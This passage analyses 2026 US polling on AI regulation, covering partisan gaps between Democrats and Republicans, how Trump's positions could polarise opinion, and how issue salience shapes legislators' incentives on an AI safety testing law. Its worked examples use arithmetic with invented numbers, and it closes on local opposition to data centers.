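In a 2019 study, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found direct evidence that Trump can have such an effect. He had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so they could tell some people that he supported the liberal version of a policy and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans on average moved toward whichever version they heard he favored. But in experiments published in 2011, John Bullock found that when people also read details of a policy, those details influenced them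 at least as much as the parties' positions did.

How far apart Americans already are on AI depends heavily on the question:

| Question in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the public's interests before innovation (Fox News, May) | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump (Annenberg, Feb.–March) | 73% | 8% | 65 |

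The gap grows as the question gets closer to judging Trump. A Republican who wants strict rules for AI may hesitate to say that a government led by Trump has done too little, and a question that asks about Harris becomes largely a question about the two politicians. The polls differ in other ways too, but the table suggests how quickly agreement on safety could disappear if people began to see a testing law as a judgment of the president.

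The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) emphasizes that the 65-point gap on AI was the smallest of the eight issues it asked about. That is correct, but the center's detailed tables show a 66-point gap on lowering drug prices. AI is less divisive than immigration or inflation, which had gaps of 76 points each, but about as divisive as drug prices.

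These surveys show no sign that the parties were moving apart before the autumn. The gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether the government has done too little went from 24 points to 22. That change has a margin of error of about 10 points, allowing for the survey's weighting and treating the two samples as separate, so the gap could have widened by as much as 8 points. Opposition to data centers rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats.

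All of this predates September, when Trump rejected a slowdown. The Politico poll from that month found his voters especially keen to keep America's lead in AI, which might be an early sign of division. But AP-NORC found little difference between the parties on the importance of innovation. Trump has opposed limits on growth while praising companies for agreeing to outside reviews, so his supporters can back safety testing without feeling that they are opposing him, at least as long as it is voluntary.

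Majority support could survive a large shift among Republicans. If Republicans make up 45% of voters and their support for the safety side in the Fox News question fell by 20 points, to 57%, overall support would fall by 9 points, from 80% to 71%. But a Republican legislator facing a primary would then have much less reason to defy the president.

### Large majorities and weak pressure

Legislators care less about how many people support a law than about how many will vote, donate or campaign because of it. Political scientists call the importance that people attach to an issue its salience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of voters support a testing law and 20% oppose it, but that only 2% of the supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 10% of the opponents. A legislator who votes for the law then loses

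20% × 10% = 2% of all voters,

while one who votes against it loses

80% × 2% = 1.6%.

Voting against the law is the safer choice for a legislator, even though four in five voters want it. The opponents may include people who work for AI companies or have invested in them, and who expect the rules to cost them money directly. Most supporters would gain only a somewhat lower chance of a disaster they have never experienced.

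An accident could reverse this without changing anyone's opinion of the law. If news of an accident doubled the share of supporters who would base their vote on the issue, from 2% to 4%, a politician who voted against the law would lose 3.2% of voters. Polls would still show 80% in favor and 20% against, so a researcher who measured only support would miss the change.

People who see no difference between the parties on AI regulation have little reason to choose between them on that issue, however much they want regulation. In Annenberg's spring survey, 24% of Americans thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about as well as Trump, the highest share for any of the eight issues. If the parties took clearer positions, voters could hold them to account more easily, but the party experiment suggests that voters might also start to ignore the arguments.

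None of these figures directly measures how much AI matters when people vote. The share of Americans who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer, which suggests that general attention wasn't growing. Opinion can also change without making people more willing to act. Battiston and colleagues found that a warning about AI raised demand for intervention but not willingness to sign petitions.

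Data centers may be the exception. In the June and July survey, 44% of Americans *strongly* opposed a new one in their area, up from 31% in the spring. People can object to a data center near them at a planning meeting. They have no local site or meeting for objecting to a missing safety test, so legislators will probably hear more from voters about data centers than about the AI models inside them.
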